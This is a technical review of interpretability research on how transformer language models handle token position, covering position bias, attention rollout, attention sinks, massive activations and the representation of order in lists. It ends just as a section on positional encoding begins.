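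This preference for recent tokens didn't come from the position vectors. On random tokens, the second-layer head's attention still rose towards the end of the text without position vectors and with only one working head in the first layer. The post tentatively attributes this to the effect Chi and colleagues described, in which attention outputs shrink later in the text. It doesn't explain why smaller outputs should attract more attention in the second layer.

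Larger models differ in which occurrence of a repeated token most affects their predictions. In the prompts of Bajaj and colleagues, Mistral-7B favoured the continuations of later occurrences and Falcon-Mamba those of earlier ones. Gemma-2-9B's preference moved from the middle to the end as the number of repetitions grew. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) found that, with a single repeated token, a Llama model spread its probability fairly evenly over the tokens around the earlier occurrence, while other models favoured the one right after it. Researchers therefore need to measure which occurrence has more influence in the model and prompt format they are studying.

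### Why the first and last tokens tend to have more influence

Induction heads are one of many ways a token can affect later predictions. Position-bias theory estimates how much each position influences the last one after all the layers, without considering the text's content. Herasimchyk and colleagues treat each layer as a mixture of keeping the information at a position and replacing it with an average over the positions it attends to.

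```
R(l) = (1 − λ(l)) I + λ(l) A(l)
P    = R(L) R(L−1) … R(1)
```

In attention rollout, A(l) is the table of attention weights at layer l, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection. The number λ(l), between 0 and 1, is the share of the layer's output that comes from attention. The last row of P gives each input token's influence on the last position.

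Three tokens are enough to see the main effects. Suppose that every position attends evenly to itself and all earlier positions. The influence of the first, second and third tokens on the third position is then:

| Layers | Attention only (λ = 1) | Half residual (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 |
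| 10 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 |

With attention only, each added layer shifts more influence to the first token, because the second and third positions both read from it, while it can read only from itself. The residual connection preserves part of each position's own information, which favours the last token. At two and three layers, the two effects combine to give a U-shaped profile, with the middle token lowest.

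The paper proves both effects for more general attention patterns. It adds that a position encoding favouring nearby tokens shifts influence towards the end. The proofs assume that later positions never put a larger share of their attention on the opening part of the text than earlier positions do. The averaged attention patterns of real models come very close to meeting this condition.

The U-shape can appear without training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, measured how strongly the last activation responds to small changes in each input vector in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. The profile was already U-shaped, and nearly the same with and without RoPE. The trained model also had a U-shaped profile, but with sharp peaks where one document ended and another began.

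### Why influence doesn't collapse onto the first token

Wu and colleagues (2025) proved that in an attention-only model, the first token ends up with all the influence as the number of layers goes to infinity. Trained models don't behave like this, and they called this mismatch an open problem.

A residual connection alone doesn't stop influence from collapsing onto the first token. In the right-hand column above, half of each layer's output comes from the residual stream, and the first token still has 90% of the influence after ten layers. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that this collapse occurs if the sum of λ over all layers is infinite, as with any constant λ above 0. If the sum is finite, as with λ = 1/l², later tokens keep some influence however many layers follow.

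Real models have a finite number of layers, so the theorem doesn't strictly determine their behaviour. Their behaviour depends on how close they get to collapse, and small values of λ slow the collapse. The paper calculates λ from the lengths of the vectors involved. For example, if the residual stream has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 1 at a right angle to it, λ is about 0.05.

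The researchers compared the resulting profiles with measured influence in ten models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, on 256-token texts from three collections. They measured influence by how much the probability of the predicted token responds to small changes in each input vector. The distance between two profiles is how far influence would have to move on average to turn one into the other, as a share of the text's length. The distance from the measured profile was 0.62 for rollout with attention only, 0.60 with λ fixed at 0.5, and 0.09 with the calculated λ. Setting one input vector at a time to zero, a more direct causal test, gave a similar result.

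The close match depends on how λ is defined. When λ is defined as a simpler ratio of vector lengths, the average distance on one text collection was 0.24 instead of 0.10, and for Qwen2.5-72B it was 0.48 instead of 0.12.

In a further test, the researchers multiplied the output of every attention layer in six models by 0.8 or 1.2 and predicted how this would change the influence of the first and last 26 tokens. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted sizes were much less accurate. For example, weakening attention in BLOOM-7B1 was predicted to raise the last 26 tokens' share of influence by 8.4 percentage points, but it rose by only 2.3. One likely reason is that the calculation keeps the original attention weights, while in the real model a change in one layer alters attention in later layers.

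### Rollout is a poor guide to individual tokens

These tests concern averages over many texts. Researchers also use rollout to find which tokens mattered in a single prompt, but it does this badly. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, compared rollout with the effect of replacing tokens in 576 prompts, using three Qwen3 models and one Llama model. In each prompt, they replaced 12 tokens, one at a time, with a random token of the same kind and recorded the change in the model's score for the correct answer.

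Rollout's ranking of the 12 tokens correlated with the measured effects at about 0.03 to 0.37 on average, depending on the model and task. Its correlation with closeness to the answer was between −0.91 and −0.54, so it mostly ranked early tokens above late ones. The measured effects had almost no relation to position, because the relevant fact could be anywhere in the prompt.

The bias comes from the number of routes from a token to the answer position. At each layer, a route either stays at its current position or jumps to a later one. In a 28-layer model, there are 28 routes from the token just before the answer position and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. Rollout adds up all the routes, so an early token's total can be large even though each of its routes may contribute almost nothing.

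Jin and colleagues propose a score based only on a token's shortest route. Each step has a distance of 1 divided by its weight, so a step with a weight of 0.01 has a distance of 100, and the token's score is 1 divided by the total distance of its shortest route. This score had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with the measured effects. The measurements themselves were noisy, since the effects of two different random replacements of the same token had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.71 with each other. For the token that contained the answer, the shortest route was a single step to the answer position in at least 94% of prompts. Including the length of the value vectors didn't improve the score, and made it slightly worse on Wikipedia text. The contribution formula correctly describes what a head adds, but attention weights alone can be good enough for ranking tokens.

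The two papers are compatible. Averaging over thousands of texts cancels out the effects of content and leaves the positional profile, while in a single prompt content usually matters more than position. Jin and colleagues tested only the version with λ fixed at 0.5, which also did poorly on averages. Their prompts had at most 307 tokens and one-token answers, so the results may not carry over to long documents.

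### How well models use the middle of a long text

Interest in position bias grew after "Lost in the Middle" (Liu et al., 2023) reported that models answered questions well when the relevant document was at the beginning or end of a long prompt and poorly when it was in the middle. The effect was severe in GPT-3.5 and the Claude model of the time.

By 2026, the effect depended heavily on the model and the task. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models up to DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2, found it pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and in languages other than English. Models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode, showed almost none of it. Google's *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* found no such effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash for simple factual questions, even close to the model's maximum input length.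 Smaller models still show the effect. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) found the familiar U-shape in Qwen3 models and showed that increasing attention to the middle passages could flatten it.

Harder tasks still cause trouble for large models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school mathematics problem either at the end of a long prompt or in the middle, and filled the rest with other problems. Four models released in 2026 had these accuracies, with 50 problems per condition:

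| Model | Solved problems as filler, 64,000 tokens: end / middle | Unanswered problems as filler, 8,000 tokens: end / middle |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% / 96% | 100% / 68% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% / 96% | 98% / 78% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% / 98% | 100% / 64% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% / 68% | 100% / 44% |

All four models did much worse with the target problem in the middle of the prompt when the surrounding problems were unanswered. Adding a second copy of the target at the end brought accuracy back to within 4 percentage points of what it was when the target appeared only at the end. When the surrounding problems were solved, three of the four models showed no clear difference between positions, although those prompts were eight times as long.

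Part of this failure probably occurs because the models mistake which problem to solve, rather than because they can't use the middle of the text. In the five older models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle condition matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% in the end condition. Reasoning at length doesn't fully prevent the failure, since three of the four models in the table had thinking mode on.

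Other tasks may not produce a U-shape. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) placed an instruction at five different points in a file that a coding agent always reads and found no detectable effect of position, though it could have missed a small one. Input length is a separate problem from position. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models from around the time of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

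A test of position has to keep everything else in the prompt fixed. *Mixing Matters* (2026) uses ten versions of each prompt that differ only in where the relevant document appears among nine irrelevant ones. Another version leaves out the relevant document to show how often the model can answer without it, and one includes only that document to show whether the model can answer when there are no irrelevant documents.

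Nobody has established that the U-shaped influence profile explains why models use the middle of the context poorly. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the question to future work, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that response to small input changes measures retrieval accuracy. The good results of some recent models suggest that the architecture's bias doesn't determine how well a model retrieves facts, since a trained model can attend strongly to the relevant token wherever it is. Attention to the first token isn't a reliable measure of the problem either. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that, in four models of about one million parameters, changes in the architecture affected this attention independently of how well the models recalled facts from different positions.

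## The first token and other attention sinks

Position 0 is the only position whose attention pattern never changes. The causal mask lets it attend only to itself, and a softmax over one score always gives a weight of 1:

```
a(0,0)    = exp(score(0,0)) / exp(score(0,0)) = 1
output(0) = W_O v(0) = W_O W_V h(l−1,0)
```

The feed-forward network also takes input only from its own position, so h(l,0) depends only on the token at position 0. If that token is always BOS, position 0 has the same activation in every prompt. Ruscio and colleagues checked this with eight prompts in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, and the standard deviation across prompts was exactly zero at every layer they measured.

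The activation at position 0 also becomes extremely long. Its norm (the length of the vector) develops as follows:

| Measured after | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Block 1 | 19.9 | 6.0 |
| Block 6 | 593.7 | 265.0 |
| Block 21 | 594.6 | 268.8 |
| Last block | 248.0 | 325.8 |

In the middle of both networks, the norm at position 0 is about 14 times the norm at ordinary positions. Most of this norm comes from a few very large entries, called massive activations. Position 0 is usually also an attention sink, meaning that most later positions give it a large share of their attention regardless of the text.

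### How massive activations arise

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward networks add huge values to a few entries of the residual stream. This happens in the second block of Llama 2 7B and the seventh block of Qwen3 8B. Later blocks change these entries very little, so the values persist until one or more blocks near the end add values of similar size and opposite sign. Mistral's norm in the table doesn't fall at the end, so it's worth checking the last layer of each model.

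The feed-forward networks in these models multiply two linear functions of their input, so their output can grow with the square of the input. For an affected entry k, the output is approximately:

```
FeedForward(x)_k ≈ λ (s · x)²
```

Here x is the normalised input, s is a fixed direction and λ is a large number. If λ is 100, an input with s · x = 0.5 adds 25 to the entry, while one with s · x = 10 adds 10,000. The affected entries have nearly the same s, so they grow together and stay in almost the same ratios.

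At position 0, attention applies the same linear map in every prompt, and this map turns the activation of almost any token towards s. In the seven models Sun and colleagues tested, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary produced massive activations at position 0, but rarely did so at later positions. Most of the tokens that did not produce them at position 0 were rare characters whose input vectors had hardly changed during training.

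Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* that attention outputs shrink at later positions, as Chi and colleagues had found in an untrained model. This shrinking is another signal that feed-forward networks could amplify. In Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, the first attention layer's output has an average norm of 0.87 at position 0, 0.82 at position 1 and 0.59 at position 64. Position 0 has the largest norm because its value vector isn't mixed with others.

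Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) found evidence that unmixed values cause attention sinks. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, they forced the sixteenth token of a text to attend only to itself in every layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of heads that gave this token more than 30% of their attention rose from 0.1% to 74%, and the token's norm also grew. Giving the first token's key a different RoPE position hardly affected the sink.

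Kiya and colleagues also used texts made of one repeated token, so that attention at every position averages identical values. Massive activations then appeared at all positions in Llama-3.2-3B, although the positions after the first spread their attention over several tokens. The effects were weaker in Mistral-7B, and in Pythia-1B the result depended heavily on which token they repeated.

### From a massive activation to a sink

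Each attention layer first normalises its input, which makes vectors with massive activations nearly identical. For example, rescaling the vector (600, 3, −2, 1) so that its average squared entry is 1 gives about (2.00, 0.01, −0.01, 0.00). Rescaling (600, −4, 1, 5) in the same way gives about (2.00, −0.01, 0.00, 0.02). Because the large entry dominates the average, the small entries that distinguish the two vectors shrink almost to zero.

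The keys computed from such vectors are also nearly constant, so a head can learn queries that match this key, which makes the head attend to the position in any text.

However, sinks don't need massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and measured the sink ratio, which reflects how many heads attend strongly to a sink. Adding an extra normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the sink ratio fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. In another version, the training loss covered only positions from 1,024 onwards. The largest activation rose to 38,470, while the sink ratio fell to 13.0%. A plot of norms can therefore miss a sink, and a very large norm doesn't show how much attention a position receives.

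### Full stops and newlines

Massive activations occur at position 0, but they can also occur at later full stops and newlines, even though these tokens can attend to all the preceding text.

Sun and colleagues attribute this to the tokens' input vectors, which point in nearly the same direction as the learned scaling weights of the normalisation step. The normalised vectors are therefore unusually long, and in early layers several heads make each token attend mostly to itself. Its value vector then stays largely unmixed with those of other tokens, as at position 0, and the same feed-forward network amplifies it. Kiya and colleagues leave open whether unmixed values explain the sinks that occur naturally in the middle of a text.

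An analysis may therefore need to exclude more than position 0. Probes commonly use a sentence's last token, which is often a full stop.

### Does the sink belong to BOS or to position 0?

Ruscio and colleagues conclude that the sink depends on the BOS token. When they moved BOS to position 8, the head that attended most strongly to that position gave it an average of 92% of its attention in Llama-3.2-1B and 94% in Mistral-7B. When they instead replaced BOS at position 0 with a random uncommon token, the figure for position 0 fell below 5% in Llama.

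The paper's results fit this conclusion only partly. After BOS was moved, position 0 in Llama still received 59% of the attention in its strongest head. In Mistral, position 0 received 27% with BOS in its usual place. The paper reports only "below 40%" for the random token, which doesn't show a drop.

Kiya and colleagues swapped BOS with the sixteenth token in 100 texts and found two sinks. The table shows the share of heads that gave each position more than 30% of their attention on average:

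| Model | First position, BOS in its usual place | First position after the swap | BOS as sixteenth token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 92% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 89% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 17% | 64% |

Peng and colleagues removed BOS altogether, with similar results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of heads with a sink at position 0 fell only from 94% to 89%, and it didn't fall at all from the third layer onwards. In Mistral, the share fell from 87% to 2%.

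The conflict over Llama-3.2-1B is harder to resolve. Without BOS, Peng and colleagues still found a sink at position 0 in 79% of this model's heads. This contradicts the finding of less than 5% attention in the strongest head, unless the choice of first token or layer explains the difference. Given the vocabulary test by Sun and colleagues, it seems more likely that nearly any first token becomes a sink in Llama models, and that BOS also becomes one at any position. In Mistral, the sink is mostly at BOS, wherever BOS is placed.

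Training probably determines which of these happens. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), models trained with BOS always first lost the sink when BOS was removed, while models trained without BOS formed a slightly weaker sink at whatever token came first. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) put a fixed token at a chosen position in every training text. The fixed token became the sink when it was placed near the start, but the first token was the sink again when the fixed token was placed about 16 or more tokens in. Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's behaviour to training with a limited attention window, which soon excludes BOS, but they leave a detailed test to future work.

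### Softmax or collapsed representations?

The most common explanation for sinks starts from the softmax, whose weights must add up to 1. A head therefore can't attend to nothing, but if no earlier token is useful, it can leave the residual stream almost unchanged by attending to a token with a very short value vector. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, calls this a no-op.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. In its example, a model must combine information from the context at a trigger token and output zero everywhere else. Any softmax attention model that solves this task has a sink. ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to add up to 1, can solve it without one. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) adds that, under certain assumptions, training a softmax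 model can produce a sink at token 0 even if the task doesn't require one.

Balasubramanian (2026), in *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, argues that the cause is more general, and that any mechanism that weights its inputs by learned similarity tends to concentrate on a few of them, while its representations collapse into a small number of dimensions. The largest average share of attention on one token peaked at 0.57 to 0.78 in nine GPT-2 and Pythia models. A comparable measure peaked at 0.23 to 0.31 in four Mamba models, which have no softmax attention. Fixing Mamba's input-dependent gate at its average value removed the concentration.

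In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) prove that later activations in a simplified Mamba model almost always converge to the first token's direction or its opposite. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, concentration on the first token increased with depth.

These results show that a model can concentrate on one token without a softmax. Balasubramanian treats this concentration and the collapse of representations as two effects of the same mechanism, so the results don't show that collapse causes the much stronger sinks in transformers.

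The evidence that transformers need a no-op is more direct. Sun and colleagues kept the softmax but added a gate that can switch off a head's output depending on the current activation. The sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 4.5%, with no loss of prediction quality. With a gate that didn't depend on the input, the ratio was still about 42%.

Kimi K3 and some other recent models have such gates. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use linear attention, and the other 24 are gated full-attention layers, which attend to the whole text. Outliers can remain in models with gates. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found massive activations in 12 public models that mix layer types, including gated Qwen3.5 models. The activations were largest just before the full-attention layers.

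### Do sinks carry content?

Under a causal mask, position 0 can attend only to itself. If every prompt starts with the same BOS token, the activations there are therefore identical across prompts, and no probe can recover a topic, a truth value or a user's intention from them.

*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) changed the attention mask in one layer to let BOS attend to the whole prompt. BOS could then carry information about the prompt, and later tokens attended to BOS less. Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy on four image-and-text benchmarks rose from 77.3% to 78.6%, so the model could apparently use the information.

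Without a fixed BOS token, position 0 can carry the identity of the first token. Ruscio and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-3B 300 prompts that differed only in their first token. For two heads that attended strongly to position 0, that token's identity explained 91% and 86% of the variance along the main direction of the head's output. If most true statements in a dataset began with "The" and most false ones with "A", a probe at position 0 could separate them without using any information about truth.

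By contrast, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the first token's activation in Qwen3-4B, which also has no BOS token, points in nearly the same direction for different inputs once the massive activation has formed. Both findings can be true, because a small remaining difference between activations can be enough to identify the token.

Ruscio and colleagues trained probes to identify which of four topics a passage was about. At the positions with the strongest sinks, accuracy was 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy was highest, at about 40%, at positions that received very little attention. But it was also 31% in Llama and 34% in Mistral at position 0, where the fixed BOS token carries no information about the topic. With only 64 passages, differences of this size may be mostly noise.

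Sinks later in the text can attend to earlier tokens, so the causal mask doesn't prevent them from carrying information about those tokens. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes no-op sinks from broadcast sinks. A no-op sink has a very short value vector, less than a fifth of the usual length in the paper's data, so it adds little to the positions that attend to it. A broadcast sink has a value vector of normal length and sends a substantial update to many positions, in almost the same direction each time. The paper reports both kinds in vision transformers, which have no causal mask, so it's unclear how common broadcast sinks are in language models.

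A sink can also affect the output without carrying any information about the prompt. *Contribution Weights* (2026) argues that sink values point away from the values of meaningful tokens and so suppress weak signals. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that removing the dominant entry from sink keys made multimodal models perform worse. A constant vector can have such effects in the same way a bias term does.

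### How to handle outlier positions

One outlier is enough to distort an average. Suppose that a text has one sink vector of norm 593 and 20 ordinary vectors of norm 42, all at right angles to each other. The contributions to the mean over the 21 positions are:

```
sink:            593 / 21        ≈ 28.2
ordinary tokens: √20 × 42 / 21   ≈  8.9
length of mean:  √(28.2² + 8.9²) ≈ 29.6
```

The mean has a cosine similarity of 28.2/29.6, or about 0.95, with the sink vector. If a second text has the same sink vector but 20 unrelated ordinary vectors, the two means have a similarity of about 0.91, compared with 0 without the sink. The sink would also account for about 91% of the variance within each text, so the first principal component would mostly separate position 0 from the other positions.

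Real activations usually share a common direction, so the ordinary vectors contribute more to the mean. If all 20 ordinary vectors were identical, the mean's similarity to the sink would be only 0.58. The sink still distorts the mean a lot, especially in short texts.

A basic check takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a varied set of prompts and plot the median norm at each position, separately for each layer.
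2. Mark the positions with norms far above the layer's median. There is no standard cut-off, but five times the median would easily catch an outlier that is 14 times as long as usual. Look for full stops and newlines by token as well as by position, because their positions vary between prompts.
3. Plot the attention that each position receives, to find sinks with ordinary norms.
4. Run the analysis with and without the marked positions, and report both results and the exclusion rule.

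*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) plots norms by position for GPT-2 small. The norm at the first position is more than ten times as large as at the others, except in the earliest layers and the last one, so a researcher who checked only the last layer would miss the difference.

In models that mix layer types, the position with the largest activation can change from layer to layer. Su and colleagues therefore choose the token that receives the most attention across all full-attention layers and follow it through the network.

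Suitable cutoffs for excluding attention sinks depend on the length of the text. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) studies what heads read in long texts, so it excludes BOS, the first 64 positions, newlines and any token that receives more than 5% of the attention, and reports the attention to these separately. The same rule would exclude every token in a 20-token prompt, because they all fall within the first 64 positions.

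Analysts should normally exclude known outliers from means, principal components and average similarities. Cosine similarity ignores norms, but a fixed BOS token still adds a perfect match to every comparison between two prompts. Scaling all vectors to the same length before averaging limits an outlier's influence to that of one ordinary token, though the sink remains in the average.

Reporting the first position separately is sometimes better than excluding it as an outlier. Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. The relative error was unusually small at the first position, yet replacing the activation there with its approximation damaged the model's predictions more than at other positions. Averaging the error over all positions would hide this.

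### Removing the sink from the model's input

Leaving position 0 out of an average of activations doesn't affect the model, because the activations have already been computed. Removing BOS from the input, blocking attention to it, or zeroing the large entries in its activations is an intervention. Heads that attended to the sink then attend elsewhere or receive a different vector from it, which can change the activations at every later position.

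The consequences differ between models. On texts of up to 64 tokens, Peng and colleagues found that removing BOS raised the loss from 2.66 to 2.79 in Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it from 2.44 to 2.39 in Mistral-7B. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports that removing BOS greatly reduced performance in its models trained with BOS. When Su and colleagues set only the four largest entries to zero before each full-attention layer in six mixed models, average accuracy fell by between 22% and 64% of its original value.

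Removing BOS may not remove the outlier. In a Llama model, the first word of the prompt then moves to position 0 and will almost certainly develop massive activations itself. Its activation contains nothing about the rest of the prompt, and the analysis loses an ordinary word. A second BOS token added by mistake can cause a similar problem, since it attends only to BOS tokens. The safer default is to run the model with the input format it was trained on and exclude the outlier positions afterwards.

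## Deciding whether position means index, distance, order or role

A token's "position" can mean its index in the sequence, its distance from another token, its order among similar items, or its role in the text. Take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as an example. The first "John" is at index 3 if every word and punctuation mark is one token and there is no BOS token. It is also 10 tokens before the last token, it is the second name, and it is the last token of the first clause's subject, "Mary and John".

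Adding "It was late." at the front changes only the index. Other edits change only one of the other labels:

| Beginning of the sentence | Index | Distance to last token | Order among names | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, | 3 | 10 | second | end of subject |
| It was late. When Mary and John went to the store, | **7** | 10 | second | end of subject |
| When Mary and John went back to the store, | 3 | **11** | second | end of subject |
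| When she and John went to the store, | 3 | 10 | **first** | end of subject |
| When Mary met John close to the store, | 3 | 10 | second | **object** |

A label can change without the activation changing. The word "back" comes after the first "John", so the causal mask ensures that it can't affect the activation at that "John". Only a later position can contain information about its distance from "John".

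Some papers use "role" more broadly. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe the sequence 2, 1, 7 as three pairs of a content and a role, where the roles are "first", "second" and "third". For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef.", the roles are "subject", "verb" and "object". Given only a sentence's pairs, a small trained network explained more than 60% of the variance in three language models' activations at the full stop. But every sentence had the same structure, so the subject was always the first noun, and the result can't show whether the models represent "subject" or "first noun".

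### The first or the second name

The sentence about Mary and John comes from the indirect-object task, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) used to study GPT-2 small. The correct continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In 99.3% of such sentences, the model gives the name that occurs once a higher probability than the repeated name. A few late attention heads attend from the last token to a name and copy it. Four earlier heads reduce their attention to the repeated name by sending two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about its position.

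To separate the signals, the researchers replaced the output of the four heads with their output on altered sentences. They measured the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", which was 3.55 before the change. The results roughly fit a sum:

```
score difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name
```

Each signal counts as 1 if it is unchanged and −1 if it is reversed. Reversing only the position signal should give a difference of −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, so "John" now scored higher than "Mary". Reversing only the name signal lowered the difference to 1.77, so "Mary" still scored higher.

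Wang and colleagues reversed the position signal by swapping the first two names. In the example, this moves the first "John" from index 3 to index 1, from 6 to 8 tokens before the second "John", and from second name to first, so the signal could encode index, distance or order. When they took the heads' output from sentences with a longer beginning, the score difference hardly changed (from 3.56 to 3.57), so the signal doesn't depend on the index. But the two "John" tokens were still the same distance apart, and they expected the signal to mostly encode that distance.

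Further evidence for order comes from *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, where Nanda, crediting Variengien, reports that this information can be patched between templates in which the first and second names have different indices. The post gives no figures and doesn't specify whether the distance between the repeated names also differed, although it does differ between many of the original paper's 15 templates. Later work has adopted the order reading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the main signal as an instruction to avoid attending to either the first name or the second, depending on the signal's value. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also treats the signal as having these two values.

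### Positions counted in words and characters

This result led Nanda to ask whether models also track which word a token belongs to. Nanda gave GPT-2 small prompts with a fixed beginning of about 19 tokens, followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. Nanda then trained a probe on the residual stream after layer 3, at the last token of each word, to predict whether the word was the first, second and so on. Because the words varied in length, the token at index 22 could end the second, third or fourth word. Among tokens at the same index, the probe's predictions still tended strongly towards the correct word number, especially for the early words.

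The experiment took a few hours, and Nanda lists several weaknesses. Index and word number were still correlated, and the probe could also have relied on the leading space, since a last token beginning with a space must be a one-token word. Nanda didn't record the probe's accuracy or test whether the model uses the information.

The relevant distance can be a count of characters rather than tokens. To break lines at a fixed width, a model has to know how many characters it has written since the last line break, as *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) explains. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that the average activations for different character counts in Llama-3.1-8B form a helix-like curve. Removing the three main directions of this curve at layer 5 made the model's line breaks much less accurate at every width tested, which is causal evidence that the model uses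 a character count.

### Order in a list of facts

Much of the research on order uses lists such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", with one object in each box. To predict what Box Z contains, a model has to connect, or bind, each box to its content. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) describes vectors called binding IDs that mark which items belong together. Subtracting them reduced accuracy to chance.

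Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that list order determines which object the model binds to which box. At layer 8 of Llama2-7B, the activations of the boxes named in the question are arranged along one direction in list order. In one prompt, seven boxes held coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. When the researchers moved the first box's activation along this direction in six equal steps, the model's answer for that box changed from coffee to stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. The model repeated "map" and skipped "coat" because each place in the list covers a range of values along the direction, so a step can stay within one range or jump over the next.

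A text can have more than one order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts with several facts about each person. For example, a text might mention Sean before Jose, and give each person's birthplace before their current city. Two directions in the activations formed a grid, with one direction for the order of the people and the other for the order of the kinds of fact. Jose's current city is at "second person, second fact" in this grid.

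In a list of similar sentences, an item's order also largely determines its index and its distance from the question. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, separated order from distance. Each prompt listed four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", followed by a question about one of them. Zhou measured how the activation at the last token changes when the question is about the second fact instead of the first, and averaged the change over many lists. Adding this average change to the last-token activation for a question about Petra in a new list should make the model answer with Freya's food. Across all twelve switches from one fact to another, Qwen2.5-7B gave the intended answer in 84% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 54% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36%. Adding random vectors of the same length almost never produced that answer.

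Zhou then lengthened some facts or inserted filler text, so that the second fact, for example, was no longer at its usual distance from the question. When order and distance predicted different answers, the models gave the answer predicted by order more often than the one predicted by distance, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama.

The models also seem to count facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In all three models, activations for questions of this kind were closer to the average for the fact's place than to the average for the name's place in at least 96% of cases. A claim about order should therefore state what the model counts.

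Order dominates only in some layers. The last token's activation first reflects mainly the name in the question, then the order of the fact, and, near the output, the answer. In one set of Gemma prompts, adding the average change worked in 44% of cases at block 22 and in none at block 23.

### Finding an item by order, content or pointer

In longer lists, models rely less on order. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguish three ways of finding an answer, using pairs of prompts like these:

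- **Original:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Altered:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They copied the last token's activation from the altered prompt into the run on the original one. The new answer shows what kind of information the model used:

| Mechanism | Information in the copied activation | New answer |
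|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second person | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

The causal mask makes the reflexive mechanism necessary. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the answer "Tim" comes before "tea" in the list, so the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, and the model can't find "Tim" by searching for that information. It first has to get a pointer to "Tim" from somewhere later in the text.

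The model could also have answered "pie" because the copied activation already contained that answer. To test this, the researchers changed the altered prompt so that its answer was "cod", which didn't appear in the original. Copying the activation at the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did, so the activation contained a pointer at the first layer and the answer itself at the next.

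In lists of 20 groups, Gemma-2-2B relied almost entirely on the positional mechanism for the first and last groups. For the middle groups, that mechanism accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers came from groups near the correct one. Nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters showed similar patterns. Zhou's results fit this pattern, since Qwen's success rate fell from 76% with four facts to 34% with eight.

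### How positional encoding affects the use of order

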